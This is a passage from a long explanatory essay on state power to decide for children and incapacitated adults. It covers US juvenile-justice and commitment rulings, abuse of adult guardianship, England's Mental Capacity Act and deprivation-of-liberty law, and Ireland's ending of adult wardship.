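- the privilege against self-incrimination
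- unless there is a valid confession, sworn witnesses whom the child's side can cross-examine

The Court did not decide whether a child is entitled to a transcript or an appeal, or what procedure a judge must follow when choosing what to do with a delinquent child.

Fortas rejected the premise of the Crouse decision. He wrote that an "industrial school" confines a boy among guards, whatever its name. He called the meaning of parens patriae "murky" and found no trace of the doctrine in the history of criminal law. He also argued that even a well-meaning judge needs procedure to find out what happened. His best evidence came from New York, where most children in juvenile proceedings had lawyers. Of 10,755 cases against boys there in 1965–66, judges dismissed 2,242 for lack of proof. Some of those boys may have been guilty, but without lawyers, many who were innocent could presumably have been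 confined as Gerald was.

He also doubted that children received the benefits promised in exchange for their rights. The proceedings were supposed to be confidential, yet police commonly passed juvenile records to the FBI and the armed forces, and in some places to private employers. He cited the sociologists Stanton Wheeler and Leonard Cottrell, who thought a child may feel tricked when a kindly, informal hearing ends in stern punishment. In any case, states could keep separate courts and gentle judges while giving children notice and a lawyer.

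Justice Potter Stewart dissented. He thought the Court was imposing the rules of a criminal trial on proceedings meant to correct a child's condition, and that this would turn juvenile courts back into criminal courts. He recalled James Guild, a twelve-year-old who was tried for murder in nineteenth-century New Jersey with every constitutional formality and hanged. Justice John Marshall Harlan took a middle position and would have required notice, a lawyer and an adequate record, but not the other safeguards, which he feared would make the hearings too rigid.

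Stewart was right that a fair trial does not guarantee a humane sentence. But Gerald received neither, and an adult convicted of the same offense would have been home by the end of the summer. Informal hearings can only be defended as a kindness to children if they usually lead to kinder treatment, and Gerald's led to a sentence of up to six years in an institution.

### Confinement for a person's own good

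*Gault* covered how states decide whether a child has broken the law, but not when they may confine someone accused of nothing. In *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), the Supreme Court considered the case of Kenneth Donaldson, who spent nearly fifteen years in a Florida mental hospital after his father had him committed. He was not dangerous, and a halfway house had offered to take him, but the superintendent insisted on releasing him only to his parents. The justices held unanimously that a state may not simply confine a person who is dangerous to nobody and can live safely in freedom, alone or with willing help. Neither a diagnosis nor a belief that the person would be more comfortable in hospital was enough to justify confinement. The justices did not decide whether a state could confine such a person to treat him.

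*Parham v. J.R.* (1979) gave children much less protection. Georgia let parents and guardians commit children to state mental hospitals without a hearing. Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that the children's own liberty was at stake, and that the risk of error called for a neutral person to review each admission. But he thought a doctor at the hospital could be that person, provided the doctor was free to refuse admission, looked into the child's background and interviewed the child. Someone also had to review the case periodically. He reasoned that parents usually act out of affection, that a formal hearing would set them against their children, and that judges are no better than doctors at diagnosis.

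These reasons apply better to a family than to J.R., who had lived in seven foster homes before the county's child-welfare agency had him admitted to hospital at the age of seven. The Court still allowed the state to admit its wards in the same way, presuming that the agency was acting in the child's interests. Justice William Brennan, dissenting in part, wanted a hearing before the state could hospitalise its wards. He had the better argument, because an agency with a hard-to-place child has a motive for hospitalisation that an affectionate parent lacks.

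A state can also fail a child by leaving him with an abusive parent. Social workers in Winnebago County, Wisconsin, received repeated reports that Joshua DeShaney's father was beating him. They briefly took custody of Joshua in 1983 but returned him to his father. A caseworker visited regularly and recorded suspicious injuries. In March 1984 the father beat Joshua, then four, so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. Joshua and his mother sued the county.

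They lost six to three. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) that the Due Process Clause limits what a state may do to people but does not generally oblige it to protect them from one another. The state owes a duty of care to people it holds in custody, because they can no longer look after themselves, but Joshua was at home when his father attacked him. Brennan, dissenting again, pointed out that Wisconsin had directed reports of abuse to its child-protection agency, so neighbours and doctors who passed on their suspicions would naturally think they had done their part. Rehnquist replied that the people of Wisconsin could change state law to make officials liable for such failures, though Joshua, who was four, was too young to ask for that change himself.

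## Adult guardianship in the United States and its abuse

American states also act as parens patriae for adults, mostly through probate courts, which otherwise deal largely with wills and estates. An adult ward may have run her own life for seventy years. In the worst cases, she loses control of it to a stranger who charges her for acting as her guardian.

### From petition to annual report

States differ in the details. In Minnesota, according to the Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Guardianship of Adults* (2025), an ordinary case goes like this:

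1. Anyone interested in the adult's welfare can ask the court to appoint a guardian. The petitioner is often a relative but may be a care provider.
2. The court sets a hearing. It may send a "court visitor" with no stake in the outcome to deliver notice in person, explain what the adult could lose, and ask what she thinks of the proposed guardian. The visitor then gives the judge a written recommendation.
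3. The court appoints a lawyer for the adult unless she already has one or waives the right.
4. The judge must find "clear and convincing evidence" that she lacks the understanding to make personal decisions and cannot meet her needs for such things as food, shelter and medical care, even with help. The judge must also find that nothing less restrictive would work, such as a health care directive or supported decision-making, in which people she trusts help her to decide for herself.
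5. The guardian receives only the powers for which the adult has a "demonstrated need", and she keeps the rest. A full order transfers every available power, while a limited one might cover only medical treatment. In Minnesota a guardian makes personal decisions, and a conservator manages money.
6. Each year the guardian reports to the court on the ward's condition. The ward can petition to change the arrangement or end it.

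In an emergency, a judge can appoint a guardian before anyone notifies the adult. The appointment lasts up to 60 days, and the judge can extend it once for 60 more.

Most of these protections apply before the appointment. Afterwards, court staff check that the annual report is complete and look for a few warning signs, such as a guardian who sees the ward less than once a month. But the guardian writes the report, and one former guardian told the auditors it would have been easy to manipulate. A judicial officer said that the court assumes "everything is fine" until it hears otherwise. Court staff defended this as ordinary judicial neutrality, since courts generally wait for someone to bring them a problem. The auditors replied, convincingly, that this approach relies on wards to take legal action against the person who controls their lives, even though they are under guardianship because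 they cannot look after their own needs.

### How many wards there are

The usual estimate is that 1.3 million American adults are under guardianship or conservatorship and that their assets total at least $50 billion. Thompson (2021) credits both figures to the National Council on Disability, a federal agency. The National Center for State Courts, a research body that assists state judges, estimated 1.3 million open cases in 2016, according to the National Center on Elder Abuse's *Guardianship and Elder Mistreatment*.

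The court researchers' previous figure, from 2011, was 1.5 million. Their *Limitations of "official" statistics*, published by the National Center for State Courts, describes it as a "best guess" based on four states that left out conservatorships. Bloomberg Law's *Guardians' Dark Side* (2023) uses the same number for guardianships and conservatorships together. The difference between 1.3 and 1.5 million therefore does not show whether guardianship is growing.

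Justice in Aging, an advocacy group, blames the lack of data on scarce money, old technology and court systems that each county runs differently. Even Minnesota's auditors could not establish how many wards their state had, though its courts estimated that 30,400 adults were under private guardianship in August 2024. Without a reliable count, nobody can calculate what share of wards are mistreated by their guardians.

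### What investigators have found

The broadest study, the Associated Press's *Guardianship* (1987), is nearly forty years old. Reporters examined more than 2,200 court files, chosen at random from every state and the District of Columbia. The work took a year and involved 67 reporters and editors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Move Under Way to Reform Laws Covering Guardianship of Elderly*.

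Judges approved 97% of the petitions. The ward had no lawyer in 44% of cases, and about a third of the files contained no medical evidence. Annual accounts of the ward's money were missing or incomplete in 48% of files, and only 16% held any report on the ward's condition. The main story reports that 49% of wards were absent from their hearings, but the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Analysis Yields Portrait of Elderly Wards* reports that only 8% of files showed the ward attending, presumably because many files didn't record whether the ward was there.

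Because the sample was random, this is the best evidence on what courts knew about their wards, but a court file cannot show how a guardian treated someone. An account may be missing because the guardian stole money or was merely disorganised. A judge in Providence, Rhode Island, admitted, "I don't know where the wards are, who's caring for them".

The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, selected 20 closed cases for its report *Guardianships* (2010). In each, a court or agency had already found the guardian guilty or liable. The guardians had improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people. One guardian, a former taxi driver in Missouri, embezzled more than $640,000 from an 87-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease, bought a Hummer and wrote cheques to exotic dancers. County workers found the man living in the guardian's filthy basement, wearing a knit shirt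 and a diaper.

GAO chose cases of established abuse, so, as it warned, they cannot show how common abuse is. In 12 of the 20 cases, the court failed to supervise the guardian after the appointment, and the abuse continued. In six, the court had failed to screen the guardian properly beforehand. GAO investigators also used two fictitious applicants, one with bad credit and one with a dead person's Social Security number, and met the certification requirements for guardians in all four states they tried. They had picked states that did not require fingerprint checks or lengthy training, so stricter states might have caught them. Gurnon reports in *If Your Parent Has a Guardian, Be On Guard* that a later GAO inquiry still could not establish the extent of abuse.

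Recent audits suggest that supervision remains poor. In the 62 Minnesota cases that auditors sampled, guardians often filed their reports late and faced few consequences. Florida's auditors concluded in 2025 that the state had virtually no method for overseeing its 566 registered professional guardians, according to the Miami Herald. They had reached similar conclusions four years earlier, and a deputy auditor told legislators that some of the problems were "worse the second time around". In Polk County, Missouri, the official who acts as guardian filed 24 accounts between 41 and 1,173 days late, according to the Missouri State Auditor's *New report from Auditor Fitzpatrick finds several areas in need of improvement*.

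California licenses professional fiduciaries, who manage other people's money or care for a fee. CalMatters' *'A false front'* (April 2026) reported that the licensing bureau had one employee to oversee nearly 900 fiduciaries. In 2025 the bureau took more than two years, on average, to suspend or revoke a licence after a complaint. After police arrested one fiduciary, Donna Bogdanovich, on charges of stealing $2.5 million from clients, she kept control of another client's finances for almost ten months until she resigned. CalMatters' *State prosecutors say an LA fiduciary stole millions from seniors* (August 2026) described another case and found that officials had abandoned or ignored many of the safeguards against such abuse.

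In Nebraska, Becky Stamp remained a guardian after she was arrested in November 2025 on three felony charges, which may not lead to a conviction. She had dozens of wards, and more than a month after the arrest she was still guardian to at least 25 people, according to Flatwater Free Press' *Woman charged with theft remained the court-appointed guardian for dozens*. Nebraska has a public guardian's office for people who have nobody else, but in the year before her arrest it initially turned down 98% of appointments, mostly because its caseload was full. According to Flatwater Free Press' *No capacity*, Stamp still had six wards nearly five months after the arrest, and in three of those cases the public office had refused lawyers' requests to take over. A judge who wants to dismiss a guardian needs a replacement, and Nebraska often had none.

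### April Parks and her bills

April Parks ran a guardianship company in the Las Vegas area. In 2013 she arrived with a court order to remove Rudy and Rennie North, a retired couple, from their home, and she took them to an assisted-living facility. The Norths had not known about the case, because Parks had used an emergency petition that did not require notice. Her evidence included a short letter from a physician's assistant who had seen Rennie once. The official who granted the petition had never met the couple. Their daughter lived nearby, but nobody had consulted her. Rachel Aviv told the Norths' story in *The New Yorker* in 2017.

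Parks charged by the hour and took her fees from her wards' estates. Prosecutors accused her of billing several wards for the same time. She pleaded guilty in 2018 to charges that included exploitation, theft and perjury, and a judge sentenced her to 16 to 40 years in prison.

Her crimes were extreme, but any professional guardian who charges by the hour has reason to look for wards with savings, do more for them than they need, and keep them under guardianship. Others may also benefit. The Associated Press found that hospitals used guardianship to move patients into nursing homes when Medicare stopped covering a long stay. BuzzFeed points out that the lawyers and expert witnesses, like the guardian, may be paid from the estate of the person whose freedom is at stake.

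A guardian can also profit with a judge's permission. Angelique Friend, a professional fiduciary in Ventura County, California, often hired a home-care company her husband had founded, and she also hired him as her lawyer. In six cases between 2019 and 2025, her clients paid the company $2.7 million, according to CalMatters' *She directed $2.7 million from her elderly clients to her husband's company* (2026). Court rules and the licensing bureau's code generally prohibit such conflicts of interest, but the judge approved the payments. Friend says she followed the law and disclosed the connection, but the reporters found at least two instances in which she had not told the court that her husband owned the company. Even with full disclosure, she would have been choosing carers for people who could not easily object, while her household's income depended on the choice.

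### Britney Spears and her lawyers

In 2008 a Los Angeles court gave the father of the singer Britney Spears, then 26, control of her personal and financial affairs. Over the next thirteen years she released four albums and performed a long run of shows in Las Vegas, even though she was legally considered unable to look after herself.

Those facts do not strictly contradict each other, since someone may be able to learn a dance routine but not to resist a swindler. But by the same reasoning, she should have kept the decisions she could make. Instead, the court found early on that she lacked the capacity to choose her own lawyer and appointed one for her. Her money paid that lawyer, her father, and the lawyers who argued for keeping the conservatorship.

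Britney Spears's father and her appointed lawyer could both benefit from her conservatorship without stealing. Her father received a monthly fee and a percentage of the revenue from her Las Vegas shows. He maintained that he was protecting her, and he may well have believed it, but he would have lost that income if he had decided she no longer needed protection. Her lawyer was also earning fees from a case that would end if she won.

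In June 2021 Spears told the court that she wanted the conservatorship to end and had not known that she could petition to end it. On 14 July a judge allowed her to hire a lawyer of her choice, Mathew Rosengart, according to Business Insider's *An estimated 1.3 million adults are currently living under guardianship or conservatorship* (2021). The court suspended her father in September and ended the conservatorship in November, without ordering a new psychiatric assessment. She regained her rights within four months of choosing her own lawyer, after thirteen years with a court-appointed one, though her public testimony and a large campaign by her fans must also have helped.

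### The case for the defence

Spears and the Norths are not typical wards. In 1987 about three-quarters of guardians were relatives, and the Associated Press called most guardians "dedicated, caring people" who could protect a ward from greedy relatives and con men. AARP, the American organisation for older people, also says in *Adult Guardianship* that most guardians perform their duties properly. Some wards told Minnesota's auditors that their guardians arranged medical care, dealt with paperwork and spoke up for them.

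This is probably true, and it matters because a person with advanced dementia needs someone with authority to consent to treatment. But the defenders have no better figures than the critics. An unpaid relative lacks Parks's motive to pad bills, but he may hope to inherit whatever the ward doesn't spend. He may also do the job badly without meaning to. The National Center for State Courts (2021) notes that most conservators are family members with little training.

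A quarter of guardians were not family, and Britney Spears's case suggests that family guardians need outside supervision too. This makes it hard to accept the argument, made by some judges in 1987, that guardianship was a family matter that needed no such supervision.

### Reform on paper and in practice

In 1987, California was the only state that paid court investigators to visit wards periodically, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). About twenty years ago, a newspaper investigation found that judges there were still failing to prevent abuse, and the legislature responded by creating a licensing bureau. By April 2026, the bureau was down to one employee. CalMatters' *This embattled consumer agency went 2 years without a director* (2026) reports that the governor filled the bureau's top post in July after a two-year vacancy.

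In 2017 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for states to adopt, rewrote its guardianship act. The new version includes principles of supported decision-making and a reminder to courts that guardianships are supposed to be limited, according to *The times, they are a changin* by NASGA, a group that campaigns against guardian abuse. Maine and Washington adopted it early. The act addresses courts' habit of taking away all of a person's rights because a full order is simpler to write, but it has no effect in states that have not adopted it.

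Nevada gave adults facing guardianship a right to an appointed lawyer the same year, after the Parks scandal, and this is probably the most useful of these changes. A lawyer could have told the court that the physician's assistant knew little about Rennie North and that the couple had a daughter nearby.

In 2021, while Spears was still in court, California passed a law that strengthened people's right to a lawyer of their choice and raised the penalties for conservators who abuse their position. A 2022 law directed courts towards less restrictive alternatives and made conservatorships easier to end. The poor state of the licensing bureau in 2026 suggests that the legislature found passing new rules easier than funding the enforcement of existing ones.

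The federal government does not regulate guardians. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Bob Casey asked for national data in July 2021. In 2023 Casey introduced a Guardianship Bill of Rights Act, but Congress did not pass it. A coalition of guardianship organisations published its own bill of rights in 2022, and, according to *ABA Adopts Policy on Guardianship Bill of Rights and Due Process Protections*, the American Bar Association has urged legislatures to adopt it. In 2026, after Stamp's arrest, Nebraska introduced new safeguards for private guardianships, but its legislators faced a budget shortfall and did not increase the public guardian's funding.

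There is little evidence that reforms work. The most relevant example may be a Texas programme whose reviewers have checked county guardianship files since 2019. The Texas Office of Court Administration's 2025 report says that the programme has improved compliance in the areas most at risk. The programme had begun asking courts, 180 days after a review, what they had corrected, but the answers were incomplete. *The Guardianship Program at the Office of Court Administration* (2024), from the Texas State Auditor's Office, had recommended more follow-up to find out whether courts fixed the problems that reviewers reported. Even perfect compliance would mainly show that guardians had filed their paperwork, and someone would have to visit wards to learn whether they were safer.

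Minnesota's courts acted on part of the 2025 audit. In a follow-up, the Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor found that the courts were investigating complaints on time but had not required judges to take guardianship training.

### Getting out

Courts rarely order restoration. The American Bar Association's Commission on Law and Aging and researchers at Virginia Tech looked for cases in Minnesota, Washington, Illinois and Kentucky from August 2012 to August 2015 and found only 275 terminations, according to the federal Administration for Community Living. For a rough sense of scale, a recent estimate put the number of wards in Minnesota alone at 30,400. If those had been the only wards in all four states, this would mean about three terminations a year for every thousand wards. The true rate must be lower unless the researchers missed a great many cases.

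Yet when wards reached a hearing, courts restored all of their financial rights nearly 70% of the time, according to Financial Advisor. The success rate for all wards could be lower, since those who get a hearing presumably have the strongest cases or the most help, but the figure suggests that some who never apply would win.

Many wards have no prospect of recovery. In the 1987 files, the average ward was 79, and courts usually closed cases because the ward had died. Someone with progressive dementia is unlikely to regain capacity, but a young adult with a serious mental illness may need a guardian for only a few years.

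Guardianship itself makes it harder for a ward who recovers to regain her rights. Courts generally rely on clinicians' statements and the ward's words and behavior in the courtroom, so she may need a medical assessment while someone else controls both her medical care and the money to pay for it. If her guardian opposes her, he may be able to charge his legal costs to her estate. In 1987, some states did not let wards hire lawyers because a court had already found them incompetent. In *Right to Counsel in Restoration of Rights Cases*, Pollock and Rusciano (2020) stress that the stakes are high because even a benevolent guardianship prevents a person from directing her own life.

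Some wards write to the court and get no answer. In Colorado, 68-year-old Vivian Steiner wrote to the judge who had put her under guardianship in 1984 to say that she had recovered and could leave her nursing home. The judge had not replied by the time the Associated Press contacted him. He told the reporters that a guardianship stands "unless someone calls it to the court's attention".

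## The right to make unwise decisions in England and the end of wardship in Ireland

American courts often take away all of a ward's rights in one order. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* treats each decision separately. Ireland is abolishing wardship for adults, but its courts can still appoint people to decide for those who cannot.

### One decision at a time

The English Act opens with five principles. In plain terms, they are:

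- Assume that a person has capacity unless someone establishes that she lacks it.
- Take all practicable steps to help her decide before treating her as unable to.
- Do not treat her as unable to decide merely because her decision is unwise.
- When acting or deciding for someone who lacks capacity, do so in her best interests.
- Before doing so, consider whether something less restrictive of her rights and freedom would serve the same purpose.

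The second principle requires supported decision-making. A doctor might have to use pictures, bring in a relative the patient trusts, or wait until the afternoon if the patient is confused in the mornings.

Under sections 2 and 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain makes her unable to do at least one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it for long enough, use or weigh it, or communicate a choice. A woman who cannot decide only because her son is bullying her does not lack capacity under the Act, though she may need other help.

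Nobody may infer incapacity merely from a person's age, appearance, or a condition or behaviour that invites unjustified assumptions. A court decides the question on the balance of probabilities, which means it accepts whichever answer is more likely. This is a lower standard of proof than Minnesota's "clear and convincing evidence", but the person also loses less, because the finding covers only the decision in question.

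Capacity is a threshold that a person can meet and still decide badly. Suppose an 80-year-old woman wants to lend her savings to an unreliable nephew. Her accountant would make a better decision, but he has no authority over her money if she understands the risk and can weigh it. The Act protects people's choices even though MacCormick's principle that they are the best judges of their own good is often false.

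### A woman who refused dialysis

In 2015 the Court of Protection, which hears disputes under the Act, had to decide whether this held for a choice that would kill the person making it. A woman known as C had taken 60 paracetamol tablets with champagne. According to the Global Health and Human Rights Database, she had recently been treated for breast cancer, a long relationship had ended, and her finances had worsened. She had reportedly always valued her looks and did not want to grow old. She survived, but the overdose damaged her liver and kidneys, and she refused to continue dialysis.

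Mental Health Law Online's *King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C* (2015) quotes Mr Justice MacDonald calling the case "difficult and finely balanced". C would almost inevitably die without dialysis and would probably live with it, though it was increasingly possible that she would need it for the rest of her life. UK Human Rights Blog's *The “socialite” who rejected life saving treatment* (2015) explains that the hospital argued her refusal revealed a state of mind that made her incapable of deciding. MacDonald was not persuaded. C had to be able to weigh the doctors' hopeful prognosis, but she was free to give it no weight against her own values.

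The presumption of capacity matters a great deal in a finely balanced case. It meant the hospital had to prove that C lacked capacity. MacDonald did not have to find her reasons good, and many people did not. C had died by April 2016, when the court considered whether to keep protecting her family's anonymity.

Seven years later, the Court of Protection heard the case of another kidney patient, *Manchester University NHS Foundation Trust v William Verden* (2022). Mrs Justice Arbuthnot recorded that William, aged 17, lacked capacity to make decisions about his treatment because of his learning disability, autism and ADHD. The court therefore had to decide whether a kidney transplant was in his best interests, and his wishes could be only one consideration among several. The stakes were similar for C, but because she had capacity, she could refuse treatment that would probably have saved her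 life.

William's case reveals little about whether assessors judge capacity by the choice a patient makes, because anyone could identify his lifelong disabilities without asking what he wanted. The risk is greater when a patient's refusal is the main evidence of incapacity. The Act forbids anyone to infer incapacity merely from an unwise choice, but an assessor who thinks that no sane person would refuse dialysis can record that the patient is unable to weigh its benefits. Anorexia is especially difficult because a patient's refusal to eat may look like proof that the illness has taken over her reasoning, and she could then show capacity only by agreeing to eat. Patients who accept their doctors' advice presumably face fewer assessments, even if some of them understand it no better than those who refuse.

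A House of Lords committee reviewed the Mental Capacity Act in 2014 and found that paternalism and fear of risk kept staff from respecting unwise decisions. It also found that some professionals used the presumption of capacity as an excuse for leaving vulnerable people in danger. For example, an overworked official can avoid assessing or helping a confused man living in filth by saying that he has chosen to live that way.

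### Comfortable confinement

Many people without capacity live in places they cannot leave. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles anyone deprived of liberty to a lawful procedure and a speedy court review. In England, a care home or hospital that may be depriving someone of liberty applies to the local council under the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards. The council is then supposed to commission an independent assessment of whether the arrangements are in the person's best interests. These protections therefore depend on what counts as a deprivation of liberty.

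The UK Supreme Court gave a broad answer in *Cheshire West* (2014), which concerned three people known as MIG, MEG and P. MIG lived with a carer in something close to an ordinary home. MEG lived in a small NHS children's home, where staff gave her tranquillisers and sometimes restrained her. Lady Hale, in the majority, proposed an "acid test" of whether the person was under continuous supervision and control and was not free to leave. She wrote that "a gilded cage is still a cage", and under her test it made no difference that the home was pleasant, the purpose kind or the resident content.

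The test brought far more people under the safeguards than councils could assess. Solicitors Journal's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West in landmark deprivation of liberty ruling* puts applications at about 13,700 before the ruling and 332,455 in 2023–24. Applications rose to 364,900 the next year, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, England, 2024 to 2025* (2026). Councils closed 178,140 applications that year without an assessment, about half of those they completed. Applications took an average of 126 days to complete. Only 21.1% of standard applications were completed within the legal limit of 21 days, and 118,850 applications were unfinished at the end of the year. The Law Commission, an official law-reform body, estimated that full compliance would cost £2.2 billion a year.

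Councils granted 97.5% of the applications they fully assessed. The assessments may still have been useful, because an assessor may get a care plan changed before approving it. But a check that comes four months late does little for someone in a bad home, who had to wait in the same queue as thousands of people in good ones.

### Consent without capacity

Northern Ireland's health minister wanted to narrow the law. Under his draft code of practice, people who lacked capacity could still consent to confinement by showing, in words or behaviour, that they were content with it. The region's Attorney General asked the Supreme Court whether the minister could lawfully issue the code. The court heard the case in October 2025, and on 2 June 2026 seven justices unanimously ruled that he could and overruled *Cheshire West*.

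The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026) explains that the earlier majority had departed from the European Court of Human Rights, which looks at a person's whole situation and treats no single factor as decisive. The relevant factors include supervision, how normal the home is, the purpose of the restrictions and whether the person objects. Confinement in a prison cell is the standard comparison. The justices also held that someone too profoundly disabled to form a wish to leave, or to act on one, is not deprived of liberty, because nobody is stopping them from doing anything.

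The larger change separated consent to confinement from capacity. A woman may be unable to weigh up where to live but still know and show whether she is happy where she is. If she is happy, the justices thought others should respect her view, and that she will ordinarily not be deprived of her liberty. Nobody should infer consent where there is serious doubt about her feelings. Compliance may also count for less if she takes sedatives that could suppress her objections. The justices concluded that neither MIG nor MEG had lost her liberty, and they left P's case open.

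This gives people without capacity a say that the acid test denied them, but those who say yes may lose protection. The barristers at 39 Essex Chambers note in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026) that fewer people will now have a representative, legal aid regardless of their means, or an independent assessment of their best interests. A contented resident may need these as much as an unhappy one, because she may never have seen a better home, and if she later becomes unhappy there may be no outsider to notice. The justices answered that other protections remain, including care reviews and the right to private life. The majority in 2014 evidently did not think such protections were enough.

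The European precedents also provide weaker support than they appear to. According to 39 Essex Chambers, they concerned people who had lost legal capacity for all decisions, generally because a court had appointed a guardian. Such a person may understand her home well, so it makes sense to ask what she thinks of it. In England, an assessor has already found that the person cannot make this particular decision. Three charities, Mind, Mencap and the National Autistic Society, drew the same distinction in court and lost. Nobody can appeal to the European court, because the case did not decide any individual's rights and so produced no victim.

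The new kind of consent applies only to confinement. The Care Quality Commission reminded care providers in its *CQC statement on the Supreme Court's judgment on deprivation of liberty* that this consent does not cover care and treatment. A resident might therefore be unable to consent to a blood test but still be treated as consenting to live behind a locked door.

Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* notes that the ruling took effect with no grace period. In July 2026 Judge Owens applied it to a young woman with a learning disability who was in supported living, behind locked external doors, and could not go out without staff. Her grandmother said the woman wanted to come home, but the woman had told different people different things, so the judge did not infer that she consented to the placement. The judge found that it was "clearly" a deprivation of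 liberty, but that it was in the woman's best interests. The law firm Weightmans observes in *Picking Up The Pieces* (2026) that this reasoning looks a lot like the old acid test, and that the number of cases may fall less than people expected.

### The United Nations' objection to deciding for others

The English Act restricts substitute decision-making, but a United Nations committee wants governments to abolish the practice. Article 12 of the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life. Legal capacity is the power to hold rights and make decisions that the law recognises, even if the decisions are unwise. Governments must provide the support disabled people need to exercise this capacity, with safeguards that respect each person's rights, will and preferences.

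In General Comment No. 1 (2014), the committee that monitors the convention held that offering support alongside guardianship was not enough. Governments had to end regimes in which others decide for disabled people based on their supposed best interests. The committee also rejected functional tests of capacity like the English one, arguing that governments apply them to disabled people in a discriminatory way and that nobody can accurately assess the inner workings of another person's mind. It said that if supporters cannot discover what someone wants even after significant efforts, they should follow the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences.

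The complaint about discrimination has some merit in England. Two people may weigh a decision equally badly, but only the one with an impairment of mind or brain can lose the right to make it.

Psychiatrists and lawyers have replied with hard cases. An unconscious patient cannot express any will. A man in a psychotic episode may refuse food because he believes his wife has poisoned it, and a woman with dementia may want to hand her savings to a swindler. Someone with a recurring illness may refuse the treatment she asked for when she was well. The critics argue that if nobody may ever overrule these people, some will lose their health, liberty or lives for the sake of their legal capacity.

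Defenders of the committee answer that many of these cases need no special rule for disabled people. Doctors may treat any unconscious patient in an emergency, and courts can set aside a fraudulent contract no matter who signed it. The woman with the recurring illness could choose in advance which of her wishes should prevail. Supporters of the man who fears poison can ask what he wants more generally, and he presumably wants to live.

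These answers work better for fraud and emergencies than for psychosis. A supporter who has the man fed or medicated while he protests has overridden his will, even if she interprets his deeper preferences faithfully. Like a guardian, she may also interpret them wrongly or to her own advantage. The committee's better argument is the practical one that officials overuse substitute decision-making where it is available, as American judges do with full guardianship orders. That is a reason to make it rare and hard to obtain, but it does not show that nobody ever needs it.

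### Ireland discharges its wards

Ireland has tried to comply with the convention without going as far as the committee wants. Until 2023 its High Court could make an adult a ward under the Lunacy Regulation (Ireland) Act 1871. A "committee", often one or two relatives, represented the ward's interests, and the court managed the ward's money.

The Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015, which came fully into operation in April 2023, provides several kinds of support in place of wardship. An assistant helps a person obtain and understand information, but the person decides alone. A co-decision-maker decides jointly with the person. If neither is enough, a court can appoint a decision-making representative to decide for the person on particular matters. The Act also gave the courts three years to review every existing adult ward, rather than leaving each ward to seek restoration. In each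 case the court decides whether the person has capacity and what support they need, if any, and then discharges them from wardship.

They had fallen far behind by November 2025, when 1,602 adults, or 74% of the total, were still wards, according to The Irish Times' *Fears over management of €1.7bn fund linked to slow exit from wardship* (2026). Apparently only 250 had been discharged. If so, about 300 others had left wardship in some other way, presumably mostly by dying. About 1,500 wards remained at the end of January.

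The National Disability Authority, which advises the government, studied the delay. Some families were "terrified" of managing money that the court had looked after, and wards' funds totalled more than €1.7 billion. Others did not want to start again with an unfamiliar system. Only five of the 27 wards who took part in the study had completed their discharge. Those who had left wardship without formal supports were enthusiastic about making their own decisions, but they presumably already had the fewest difficulties.

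Discharge can mean much less for someone with severe disabilities. The Irish Times' *Mother distressed that new law requires disabled son’s discharge from wardship* (2026) describes a young man who lives at home and needs two carers at all times. His parents had been his committee for about six years. Judge Mark Heslin accepted uncontested evidence that the man could not make decisions about his welfare or finances. Heslin discharged him, appointed his mother as his representative for both, and ordered a review of his capacity after three years. She was distressed at now also having to manage his money, including interim payments from a case about his injuries at birth. Heslin wrote that one would have to be "made of stone" not to be moved, but that he had to apply the law.

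The young man is no longer a ward of court, but his mother still has legal authority to decide for him, so he remains a ward in the broader sense. His clearest gain is probably the review, which will happen without his having to ask for it.

Less than a month before the deadline of 26 April 2026, Ireland enacted an amendment that kept the date but let the High Court allow more time in individual cases. Mondaq's *Assisted Decision-Making* explains that a second extension requires truly exceptional circumstances, and that every ward must have a decision about capacity by 25 October 2027. The court planned to sit through its Easter vacation to hear a large number of cases. The number of wards had fallen by only about 100 between November and the end of January, perhaps 40 a month, and the court would need to clear about 70 a month to get through the remaining 1,500 by the final date.

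Irish judges are also still deciding who should represent a discharged ward. The Irish Times' *Supreme Court to hear appeal potentially significant to wards of court* (2026) reports that the High Court refused to appoint one ward's half-sister as the ward's representative, and that the Supreme Court agreed to hear her appeal as a priority. Irish Legal News' *Supreme Court* reports a ruling that the High Court had misapplied the 2015 Act's principles when it appointed a representative for a young woman. The High Court must hear that application again.

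In August 2026 the government told the United Nations committee that it would keep its reservation to the convention and continue to allow substitute decision-making where "necessary", according to The Irish Times' *Ireland will retain substitute decision-making for disabled people when ‘necessary’, UN told* (2026). Probably nothing else would work for the young man with two carers. The risk is that courts will also find a representative necessary for people who could manage with an assistant, particularly when a worried family asks for one and the court has hundreds of cases to clear.

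## Deciding for patients who cannot decide

When a patient lacks the capacity to decide, courts have mostly asked either what is best for him (best interests) or what he would have chosen (substituted judgment). The two tests usually give the same answer, because most people want what is good for them. They are more likely to differ when a patient is very ill and the treatment that might save him is also painful.

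### One patient under both standards

David James, a professional musician of about 68, entered an English hospital in May 2012 with a problem that doctors soon solved, but he caught an infection and never left critical care. By December he had survived a stroke and a cardiac arrest, his kidneys worked poorly and he depended on a ventilator. Since the summer he had lacked the capacity to make decisions, but he still kissed his wife when she leaned towards him and smiled as he turned the pages of a newspaper.

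According to the UK Supreme Court's *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013), the hospital asked a judge to declare that doctors could withhold three treatments if James got worse. These were drugs to raise dangerously low blood pressure, a machine to do the work of his kidneys, and cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which can break ribs. The doctors all thought the treatments would be wrong for him. His family thought he would want to fight, just as he had fought cancer.

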